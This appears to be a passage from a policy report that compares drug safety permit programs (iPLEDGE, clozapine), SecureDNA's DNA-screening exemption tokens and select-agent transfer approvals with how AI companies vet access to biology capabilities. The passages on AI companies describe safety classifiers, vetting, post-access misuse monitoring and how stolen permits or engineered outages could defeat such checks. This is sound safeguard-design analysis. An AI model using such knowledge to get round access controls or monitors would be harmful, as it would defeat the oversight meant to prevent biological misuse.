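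The program's clearest success is detecting pregnancies before treatment began. IPMG counts at least 516 such cases from 2006 to 2021. In each case, the first test was negative and the second was positive, so the patient never received the drug.

A monthly test offers less protection once treatment starts. The authorization number means that a patient had a negative test a few days earlier, but it can't prevent her from conceiving during the next month. Between 62% and 72% of the patients in the registry conceived while taking isotretinoin, most commonly because they had not used two forms of contraception, had not kept to abstinence, or had used contraception that failed. Where the length of exposure was known, the median was 16 to 17 days. The 30-day limit on supply probably shortened some exposures. It also limits how much isotretinoin is left over, and patients taking leftover isotretinoin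 accounted for one to eight pregnancies per period.

The registry probably misses many pregnancies because it depends on people reporting them. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) instead used medical charts to study 8,344 patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, from 2004 to 2008. The rate after iPLEDGE began was 2.67 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment, roughly three times the registry's later rate per patient. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* also gives a higher annual rate for iPLEDGE, 0.3% to 0.5%.

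The rate at Kaiser had been 3.11 per 1,000 courses under the yellow stickers. The fall to 2.67 was not statistically significant, and with only 29 exposures in total, the study could not have detected a moderate benefit. Its hazard ratio of 0.76 has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.61, so iPLEDGE may have cut the risk by almost two thirds or raised it by about 60%. The study also compared iPLEDGE with an existing safety program, so it provides little evidence about how iPLEDGE compares with no program.

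National reports don't show whether iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies either. The FDA received 6,740 reports of pregnancies among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017. According to the Harvard Gazette, the annual number peaked at 768 in 2006 and stayed between 218 and 310 after 2011. The peak came in iPLEDGE's first year, perhaps because the new registry improved reporting. Teenage pregnancy was also declining nationally, and more women were using long-term contraception, so iPLEDGE can't account for the whole fall.

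Canada provides a rough comparison because its pregnancy prevention program is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a study of media coverage, summarizes research on 102,308 courses of isotretinoin in four provinces. Depending on the definition, 186 to 367 pregnancies occurred during treatment, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses. Kaiser's rate under iPLEDGE is in the middle of that range. The two studies counted pregnancies differently, but together they provide no evidence that authorization numbers work much better than a voluntary program.

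The numbers can also be inaccurate if the data behind them is inaccurate. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patient charts, found 249 discrepancies and questioned whether the system was effective.

### The failure of December 2021

On December 13, 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new system and many users could not log in. The company that ran the old system had withdrawn at fairly short notice, the old system's encrypted passwords could not move to the new one, and the manufacturers had trouble merging the user records. At the same time, pharmacists lost the electronic link in their own software and had to request each authorization number through the website or by phone, as the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* describes. The website crashed repeatedly and callers waited on hold for hours, according to The Hospitalist.

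A month later, the manufacturers reported that most users had access again. But a dermatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told MDedge that many patients had gone the whole month without the drug. The FDA had proposed two temporary solutions, which the manufacturers said they could not put in place quickly. Isotretinoin prescriptions fell by 3% in 2022 after growing every year since 2013. The outage may have contributed, though an annual total can't show how much.

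Bad software caused the outage, but the program's rules made its effects worse. A pregnancy test was valid for only seven days, so a patient who could not log in for eight days had to take another. If she was waiting for her first supply, she had to wait at least 19 days after the last test before repeating it, so she could lose weeks of treatment even if she had done everything the program asked.

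Delays were also common before the outage. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* covers 418 patients, of whom 9.1% started late and 8.4% had an unplanned interruption. Computer problems with iPLEDGE contributed to 13 of these 73 delays and interruptions, missed pickup deadlines to 14, and missed or delayed appointments and tests to 16. Better software would have reduced the computer problems, but not the missed deadlines and appointments, which came from the program's requirements or patients' difficulty in meeting them. The remaining cases had other causes, such as side effects, or no stated reason.

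### A lighter isotretinoin program

The 19-day wait was one of the rules dermatologists most wanted to change. In each period, 15% to 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the first pickup deadline and had to wait. Over the five periods, there were about 180,000 refusals for this reason, and the waits revealed 12 pregnancies. IPMG wanted to keep the rule because it stopped patients from starting the drug during their most fertile days. An immediate repeat test might have missed some of the 12 pregnancies, but the wait delayed thousands of patients for each one it revealed.

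At a March 2023 meeting, most of the FDA's advisers voted to change the wait and the monthly record of counseling for patients who can't become pregnant, according to MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting*. The FDA ordered the manufacturers to drop both that November and approved the revised program in February 2026. It then postponed the start of the new rules from August 8 to November 15, 2026, to allow more testing and avoid interrupting treatment, according to its *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026).

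The revised program still requires a new prescription and a new authorization number for each fill, but doctors no longer have to submit a monthly confirmation for patients who can't become pregnant. According to NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice from an association of pharmacists, the pharmacist enters the doctor's identification number and the system checks that the doctor is certified and the patient is enrolled. Missing confirmations from doctors had caused 72% to 78% of refusals for these patients. The permission still expires each month, but software can now renew it without the doctor.

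The revised program also lets doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun, a practice the FDA had tolerated since the pandemic. FDA staff had advised against this because some patients faked their results. At one large institution, 15.7% of 89 patients using home tests faked them, and in other published cases patients sent in stock photographs or edited an old picture. The FDA decided the convenience was worth the risk but requires doctors to take steps against falsification.

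### Clozapine and the end of its program

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025), and it reduces suicide risk more than other antipsychotics do. Its main users are severely ill people whom other drugs have not helped. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a very low count of infection-fighting white blood cells, which can lead to fatal infections. The risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks of treatment but never disappears.

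Patients on clozapine needed blood tests weekly at first, then every two weeks, then monthly. Their results went into a database that pharmacists could consult, as HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025) describes. The pharmacist had to verify the patient's enrollment and blood count before dispensing, so a late report could delay the drug even if the count was normal.

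The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine program on February 24, 2025, and formally ended it that June. Its review (FDA, 2025), which drew on 20 years of data from several health systems, asked whether the risk had changed since the drug's approval in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how often they tested patients' blood. The risk remained, but doctors seemed to know much more about it. The agency's advisers agreed that patients still needed the tests, but no longer thought doctors had to report the results to a central program for patients to take the drug safely.

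Patients and caregivers told the advisers that the program could make clozapine harder to get. The FDA's announcement includes no estimate of how many people missed doses or never started treatment because of it. Testimony at a hearing is weak evidence of how common a problem is, but even a few interruptions could be serious because these patients are very ill and have few alternatives.

The FDA still recommends the same schedule of blood tests. ASCP, a professional society for specialists in psychiatric drugs, pointed out that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the blood count, and that doctors can decide what is best for each patient. The FDA expects access to improve. To judge the decision, researchers would need to compare how many more people start and stay on clozapine with how many get serious infections because their tests lapsed.

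### Why the FDA kept one program and ended the other

A mandatory check before each fill is most useful when doctors would otherwise skip the test. The FDA concluded that doctors no longer needed a central program to make them monitor patients on clozapine. It had better grounds for keeping the check for isotretinoin, because the older programs had shown that many patients went without a pregnancy test when nothing enforced it. That evidence is more than 20 years old, though, and doctors may have improved since then.

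Delay is also more harmful for clozapine patients, because a gap in treatment can bring back psychosis, while a month without isotretinoin usually means another month of acne. Clozapine patients face both the risk of the drug and the risk of going without it, whereas the isotretinoin program protects a fetus from a drug that someone else takes.

### What an AI permit could verify

Both drug programs depend on a laboratory result, but an AI company has no test for intent. The virologist's statement of purpose is more like a photograph of a home pregnancy test, because the applicant supplies the evidence and may have a reason to fake it. Some isotretinoin patients faked their results even though their own pregnancies were at stake, and someone planning an attack would have even less reason to be honest.

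Each time the virologist asks for a permit, software could still confirm that she works at her institute, that a biosafety committee has approved the project, and that she has just logged in with a physical security key. These checks would take seconds and stop a thief who had only her password, or a former employee whose account was still open. They would not stop a dishonest employee with an approved project, so a human reviewer would still have to look for signs of misuse. The company could save that review for new or unusual purposes and let software renew other permits, much as iPLEDGE now does for patients who can't become pregnant.

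The company would also have to be careful about counting refusals as successes. If its system worked like iPLEDGE, nearly all its refusals would come from incomplete forms and expired permits. Readers of a report that it had blocked two million hazardous requests would then learn very little about how many attackers it had stopped.

An outage would be harder to handle than in the drug programs, because attackers would have a reason to cause one if the company unlocked the model whenever the permit system failed. But if the company locked everyone out, the virologist might lose an experiment that she could not pause. A reasonable compromise would be to let existing projects continue for a few days under their current limits, as long as the login check still worked, and to make new projects wait. The company should also extend every permit by the length of the outage, so that nobody has to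 reapply because of it.

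## One-time tokens for ordering hazardous DNA

An AI model can design the genome of a virus, but the design is only a text file until somebody makes the DNA. Biology laboratories often order DNA from a company, which can check the order before making it. This check, called DNA synthesis screening, covers both the sequence and the customer. Checking the sequence alone would turn away vaccine researchers along with attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening system, therefore includes exemption tokens, which are signed digital permissions to order DNA that the system would otherwise block. One kind can be used only once, much like the per-task permit that the virologist would need from an AI company.

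### A checkpoint outside the model

A permit for a hosted model can't stop someone from designing a virus with an open-weight model. But a DNA supplier receives the same order whether the sequence came from a hosted model, an open-weight model, or no model at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch.

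The checkpoint has become more important as synthesis has become cheaper. When scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, each base pair (one letter of the genetic code) cost more than $10. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands, according to the paper that describes SecureDNA, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024).

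SecureDNA's software runs on the supplier's computer. It cuts each order into overlapping pieces, as short as 30 base pairs, and turns each piece into a coded value. Only the coded values go to SecureDNA's database, which holds pieces of known hazards in the same coded form. The database therefore never receives the customer's design, which may be a trade secret, and the supplier can't read the list of hazards, which could help an attacker evade the check. The result is accepted, alert or denied. A company that sells DNA may overrule a denial, but the result is final for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

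### Who has to screen

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of an industry consortium monitor about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, which leaves the rest to suppliers outside it.

In 2024, the United States made DNA screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the framework, which required funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that met its requirements. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Funded laboratories will then have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify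 their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA). A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.

The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards and verify the screeners. The earlier system relied mostly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Laboratories also face heavier penalties. A violation can immediately end a laboratory's funding and bar it from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

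The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, who oversee dangerous research at each institution. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article that relays reporting by the journal Science.

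Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market.

Stricter screening makes exemptions more important because it will affect more researchers with good reasons to order hazardous DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers while keeping DNA cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

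### From a denial to a signed token

Suppose the virologist orders a gene from a dangerous influenza strain and SecureDNA denies it. She opens a request form and identifies the hazard by choosing it from a menu, entering its number in GenBank (a public library of genetic sequences), or uploading the sequence. The form goes to her institution's biosafety officer.

If the officer approves, he signs the token with his security key and a certificate showing he has the authority to do so. A higher body, such as a national biosafety agency, issues his certificate, and the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland issues the agency's. Software can check this chain instantly, so a supplier in another country can trust the officer's signature without knowing him.

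The virologist then resubmits the order with the token attached. She proves who she is with a physical security key, which costs $20 to $30, or with a code from an authenticator. The database ignores the hazards listed on the token, but only for her requests, and the order passes. The system notifies the head of her laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

The work is split much as it is for a prescription. SecureDNA maintains the list of hazards, the officer decides whether this researcher should have this item, and the supplier fills the order only if the authorization is genuine. The officer has two advantages over an AI company that approves its own customers: he or she earns nothing from the sale and probably knows the laboratory. But a pharmacist can refuse a valid prescription that looks wrong, and SecureDNA's software can't make that judgment. If the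 officer is careless, the next safeguard is a notice sent to the officer and two other people.

The token identifies the person and the hazard precisely, but a token for a named virus does not specify how much she may order. If she uploads an exact set of sequences instead, the token covers only those. A token is a consumable permission only if the system also stops her from submitting it twice.

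In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found an authentication weakness that affected the system's rate limits. A later version of the software fixed the weakness.

### A second token for the whole laboratory

SecureDNA also offers a reusable token for all members of a laboratory. Baum and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that needs DNA from avian influenza, including the strains most deadly to birds, to develop a poultry vaccine. The laboratory selects two entries in the request tool: "generic influenza A", which covers all known influenza A sequences except those unique to hazardous strains, and "high-pathogenicity avian influenza", which adds the deadly bird strains. The biosafety authority approves both at once.

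From then on, any member of the laboratory can order DNA from those strains without asking again. Each member needs a personal certificate from the head of the laboratory and a security key, and the supplier may ship only to the laboratory's registered address. Members can also print the DNA on a benchtop machine. Sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic strain need a separate token.

This is standing access, though it is narrower than the virologist's yearly approval from an AI company because it covers particular organisms instead of a whole field. The laboratory's head, the biosafety officer and the legal contact also hear about every exempted order. SecureDNA counts how many hazards each certificate matches, so its staff can look for unusual patterns.

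The designers had good reason to offer both kinds. A laboratory that works on influenza every week has usually been through a biosafety review, and its approved registration document lists the organisms it may handle. SecureDNA's software can extract that list and turn it into a token. If the officer had to approve each order separately, he would mostly be repeating the decision he made when he approved the project. Baum and colleagues consider it imperative that authorized laboratories get their DNA without delay.

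The one-time token suits requests that nobody anticipated in a registration document. A researcher may need a single gene from an organism her laboratory doesn't normally study. Or she may order thousands of variants of a harmless protein, one of which happens to match part of a hazard. She needs permission for those sequences once, not lasting access to the organism.

The laboratory token is weaker against insiders. A dishonest member of the poultry vaccine team could order anything on the list without needing new approval, and the warning would arrive among dozens of notices about ordinary orders. A busy laboratory head probably wouldn't read these carefully, given that the Kentucky doctors found their database reports mind-numbing. The token works better against an outsider who steals a member's credentials, because he would also need the physical key and the DNA would still go to the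 laboratory.

### How often the system said no

Approving orders individually is practical only if few orders need it. To find out how many would, Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on anonymized records of more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The records covered 67 million base pairs, 61 million for biological research and 6 million for storing data in DNA.

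The system flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. Roughly half of the denied genes most closely matched a regulated virus or a potential pandemic virus. Nearly two fifths came from close relatives of such viruses, and the rest could make a harmless microbe toxic. Because many of the denied genes seemed to be variants that one customer ordered together, Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would get a first denial.

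At that volume, six or seven full-time biosafety officers could review every denial in the world by hand. If each review took half an hour, 100 denials a day would take 50 hours of work. By comparison, iPLEDGE refused more than 10,000 isotretinoin prescriptions a day in the last period the FDA reviewed.

However, the estimate of 100 is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper. Baum and colleagues put the workload of a very large supplier at 300 billion base pairs a year, about 4,500 times as much DNA as they tested. Their test produced roughly 600 denied genes, so the large supplier would deny about 2.7 million genes a year, or 7,500 a day, if its customers ordered the same mix. The number of denied orders could still be below 100 a day if customers bought hazardous genes in batches of 75 or more, or if large suppliers mostly sell short, harmless pieces. Both are possible,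 but the estimate covers all suppliers, so the batches would have to be even larger or the mix much safer than in the test.

If each denied gene needed its own approval, the large supplier's customers alone would need about 470 full-time reviewers, but they might need only a handful if one approval covered a whole batch. A scheme that approves each use should therefore let a researcher cover a set of related variants with one token, as SecureDNA does.

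All these figures come from the system's designers, who chose the hazards, ran the test and judged the results. They report no random false alarms, which is supported by the fact that none of the orders for the 6 million base pairs of stored data set off a flag. But they counted a denial as correct if the gene came from a close relative of the listed hazard, and a researcher who studies one of the milder relatives might well call that a false alarm.

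The test also measured only the burden on customers. Suppliers had already made all of this DNA, presumably for legitimate researchers, so nearly every denial would have affected someone with a good reason to order. Baum and colleagues checked separately that the system recognizes listed pathogens, but the denial rate doesn't measure how many attackers the system would stop.

A low average denial rate can still leave a few people with a heavy burden. Most biologists would never have an order denied, but the virologist would nearly every time, because ordinary influenza strains share so much of their sequence with the 1918 virus that SecureDNA requires at least the generic token for any influenza DNA. With only one-time tokens, she would be back to making forty requests a year. The low overall rate keeps one-time approval manageable for biosafety officers, but specialists need the laboratory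 token to make the system bearable.

### Approvals for moving a live pathogen

American law is stricter about the organisms themselves. The Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run a program for "select agents", a government list of pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. As IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes, the two agencies inspect the places that hold these agents, and the FBI must do a security risk assessment of everyone who works with them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) revised the list and introduced tiers within it.

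Even after this vetting, registered laboratories need authorization each time they transfer a sample to one another. They must submit a request on APHIS/CDC Form 2, and one of the two agencies must authorize it before the sample leaves. The authorization is valid for 30 days. If the shipment doesn't happen in that time, the laboratories must submit a new request. The recipient reports the sample's arrival, which completes the record.

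The rule therefore combines standing access with consumable permission. Registration and FBI clearance determine who may work with anthrax, but sending a particular sample to a particular laboratory also requires a time-limited transfer approval. An AI company could divide its decisions the same way.

Approving each pathogen transfer individually is practical because a laboratory that has one sample can grow more, so it needs few transfers. For the same reason, the approval controls only the handover, and the government has to regulate possession separately. Synthetic DNA raises a similar problem, since a laboratory can copy a gene as often as it likes after the first delivery. A one-time token limits how often a researcher acquires hazardous DNA, but not what she does with it afterwards.

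There is far less evidence about how these approvals affect research than there is about the drug programs. Even an average waiting time wouldn't show the effect, because a week's delay would matter much more to a laboratory responding to an outbreak than to one planning a two-year project.

One of the best-known compliance failures happened outside the approval process. In 2015 the US military disclosed that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores for years. Both the Army and the recipients believed the spores were dead, and dead spores need no transfer approval, so a stricter approval form would not have helped.

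### Borrowing the token for an AI model

AI requests seem to need approval more often than DNA orders do. Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, which could be up to twelve times SecureDNA's denial rate. The comparison is rough, because one rate counts sessions and the other counts genes, and many of those sessions were harmless. Still, a company that wanted a person to approve each blocked request would first have to block much less. It would also need something like SecureDNA's menu of hazards, so that the approver knew exactly what each request covered.

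The biosafety officer could also sign the virologist's AI permits, extending his approval of her project to a model's help with the same organisms. Any company that recognized the certificate would accept his signature, so she wouldn't have to explain her research separately to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the permits would add to his workload, which Esvelt expects to grow a great deal under the new policy even without them.

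A hosted model has no equivalent of the registered address. DNA ordered with a stolen token still goes to the laboratory, where someone may question the delivery, whereas a thief who uses a stolen AI permit receives the answer directly. AI permits therefore have to rely more on the security key. A company could also accept permits only from computers on the institution's network, though this would inconvenience researchers who work from home.

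The two checkpoints could support each other. Baum and colleagues expect AI protein design to weaken DNA screening gradually, because a newly designed hazard may not resemble anything in the screening database. They suggest that developers offer such design tools only as hosted services and log the hazardous designs, so that screeners can add them to the database. The virologist's permit could then produce a matching DNA token for the designs she made under it. If anyone else ordered one of those designs, the supplier would refuse, even though the sequence had never appeared in any public database. But this would work only for designs from hosted models and at suppliers that screen.

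## How AI companies grant access to biology capabilities today

AI companies already vet biologists before giving them hazardous capabilities, but none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google arrangements described here issues anything like SecureDNA's one-time token or requires a new approval for each hazardous use. Some give an approved organization standing access. Others limit access to an approved purpose, within which the user may ask any number of questions.

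### OpenAI's programs for its general models

The virologist's institute could start with the models that OpenAI sells to everyone. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to be an organization, not an individual scientist. The person applying for it must be able to prove her identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and must describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. If OpenAI approves, the organization may use the program only for the activities in its application.

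These activities can be very broad. OpenAI's examples include biomedical research, vaccine development and computational biology. If the institute wrote "vaccine development" on the form, that would cover all forty of the virologist's tasks for the year and many questions an attacker would want answered.

The terms also make the institute responsible for some of the monitoring. They refer to channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The institute must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a compromised account. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the rules. The institute knows its own staff far better than OpenAI does, and the liability gives it a reason to supervise them, but it may also have reasons not to report an embarrassing incident.

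OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, then lets its models answer their dual-use questions in more detail. It still blocks material associated with weapons or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. Institutions get the application form from their OpenAI account representative, so a small laboratory without a representative may find it hard to apply.

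### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. The first customers were American organizations, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply since September. OpenAI asks whether the research has a clear public benefit, whether the organization has good safety oversight, and whether it can keep unauthorized people out. In the preview version of the application form, *Request access*, OpenAI also told applicants to expect a government ID check.

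The safeguards differ from those on a public model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting to keep it from people who would misuse it. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI does not run the automated monitors that could stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

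Instead, OpenAI monitors for misuse after it has granted access. It uses automated classifiers and account-level signals to look for signs of weapons work, unauthorized access, or use that doesn't match the customer's approved purpose. Specialists may review the riskiest cases, and OpenAI can then ask for an explanation, narrow the access or revoke it. This interrupts honest researchers less, but a thief using the virologist's account could have the answer before anyone questioned the request.

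GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would probably appeal to the virologist mainly because it refuses fewer requests. It scored 63.2% on a test based on real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, the general model it was built on. But virology troubleshooting was the one biological risk test on which it did worse than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access that existed by November 2026. The Discovery tier uses the older 5.5 model and covers everyday work such as reading literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers more advanced work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization in the Discovery tier needs a further review to move up, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly than organizations in the Research tier. OpenAI therefore monitors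 customers less strictly once it has reviewed them more closely. Whether that is sensible or risky depends on how well the review detects dishonest insiders.

Approving an organization doesn't automatically give access to everyone who works there. An owner or administrator must accept the terms, and in larger workspaces someone then turns the model on for approved users. Customers may use the model only for internal work, not in products available to outsiders. The head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through a separate academic plan, but approval covers only that laboratory.

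OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The company pays for vetted teams to use GPT-Rosalind to build defenses against outbreaks. One of the first teams, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops screening for DNA orders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a parallel access route for selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions.

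The application for sponsored teams in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* comes closest to a permit for a particular task. Applicants state who will take part, what they will do, when and where they will do it, and how they will share the results. They also answer separate questions on biosecurity and access controls. But OpenAI approves a whole project, and it uses the questions partly to find projects that deserve free use of the model, and a project that deserves it may not be safe.

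Buntz notes that the launch came shortly after President Trump postponed an order that would have created a government review of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI therefore set its own terms for government access, as it does for all other users.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for hazardous biology. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked in this way so that it could release the model for other work while it refined the classifier.

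The August 2026 update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Molecular design and virology stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Vetted professionals can get around this through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers them Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable, with safeguards meant for professional research and development. All other safeguards remain in place. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants when it launched Mythos 5.1, which only American organizations could use then. By late November, life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps their data for 30 days by default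 for safety monitoring.

Anthropic says it admits scientists based on who they are and whether their profession needs the capability. I would therefore class this as standing access, although the application may well ask about particular projects. Anthropic's grants for rare disease research came closer to approving a particular use, because the company told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers could be eligible for exemptions.

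Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the trained parameters. Both routes give standing access. They are a poor guide to how Google treats biology questions put to Gemini, its general model, because AlphaFold 3 is a specialized design tool.

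### Purposes on file, but no limit on uses

The programs differ most in how precisely they define what the user may do:

| Program | Who can get access | What the approval covers | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trusted access for biology | Vetted organizations | Activities in the application | Tied to an approved use |
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with contracts | More detailed dual-use answers | Standing, after a review of the intended use |
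| GPT-Rosalind | Vetted organizations and US university laboratories | Internal research for the approved purpose | Tied to an approved use |
| Rosalind Biodefense (sponsored teams) | Teams with a defensive project | The proposed project | Tied to an approved use |
| Anthropic's life sciences program | Vetted life scientists | Professional research and development | Standing |
| AlphaFold 3 | Anyone, or noncommercial users for downloads | Structure prediction | Standing |

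OpenAI's programs specify who may use the capabilities and for what purpose, and the company can end access when it chooses. None of them limits how many hazardous tasks a user can carry out before needing new approval.

An approved purpose is useful even if the company doesn't count uses, because the company can compare the logs with it. If the virologist's institute has approval for influenza vaccines and someone uses her account to ask about anthrax, the company has a reason to investigate. The comparison wouldn't flag questions about influenza, even if someone else was using her account. A per-use permit would force somebody to review those questions too, but they would also have to review everything else she does.

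Continuous access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the user. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026 because of export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organizations only after the US government agreed.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels

Developers of specialized biology tools have had less guidance than the large companies on who should get access. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, to fill this gap. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. It reflects informed judgment and has not been tested.

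One framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels by how much a tool could help with misuse. Level 1 includes a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Level 2 includes a broad model of protein or DNA sequences that has not been validated in a laboratory. Level 3 includes a model that redesigns a gene therapy virus to evade the immune system but probably wouldn't work for other viruses. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments. A tool may belong at a higher level if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

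The checks on users depend on the level and on where the model runs:

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to need the tool |

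A risky tool that its developer hosts therefore gets the same checks as a downloadable tool one risk level lower. Carter and Butchello's reason is that a host can watch for odd patterns of use, screen requests and block users, but loses that control once someone downloads the model.

In the lightest check, the developer confirms the user's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a suitable institution or group. A stricter check establishes that the user has a reason to need the tool. It requires evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, and perhaps a video call or government identification. To verify a project, the developer looks at grant documents or institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

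Under the framework, the virologist would have to document a specific project only if she wanted to download a level 4 model, and the developer couldn't see whether she stuck to that project after the download. A company hosting the same model could compare every request with her project, but the framework requires only that she give a reason for using it. I think it's right to require more before an irreversible release. But companies could easily ask for a specific project before granting access to a hosted level 4 tool too, and this would make their monitoring more useful.

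The level that fits a model can also change after release. Level 2 roughly fits Evo 2 as its developers released it, but perhaps not the version other researchers retrained on human viruses. A developer who assigns a level to a downloadable model has to consider how users could modify it, including in ways the license forbids.

Carter and Butchello leave tools that control laboratory equipment for additional oversight. They also note that DNA suppliers often check hazardous orders more strictly than level 4 requires, for example by asking for a biosafety officer's signature. That difference is reasonable as long as a design still has to pass a DNA supplier's checks before anyone can make it.

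### Controls on users' subjects and on training data

Evžen Wybitul's 2025 access-control design for general AI models addresses the problem that a filter can't determine who sent a request or why. Wybitul would verify users separately and give dual-use answers only to those with the right verification. The filter would then only need to detect that an answer contains advanced virology, without also judging who should receive it.

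This is a good argument for vetting people but a weaker one for vetting each use. Once the virologist was verified for virology, the filter would let her requests through, and the design would depend on her staying honest and keeping her account secure. Wybitul offers a conceptual framework, so there is no working system whose errors could be counted.

Another proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, would apply before a model is trained. It would sort biological data by how dangerous a capability an AI model could learn from it. Most data would stay open, and only the most hazardous would need tight controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, over 100 scientists have asked for stricter limits on training AI models with sensitive biological data.

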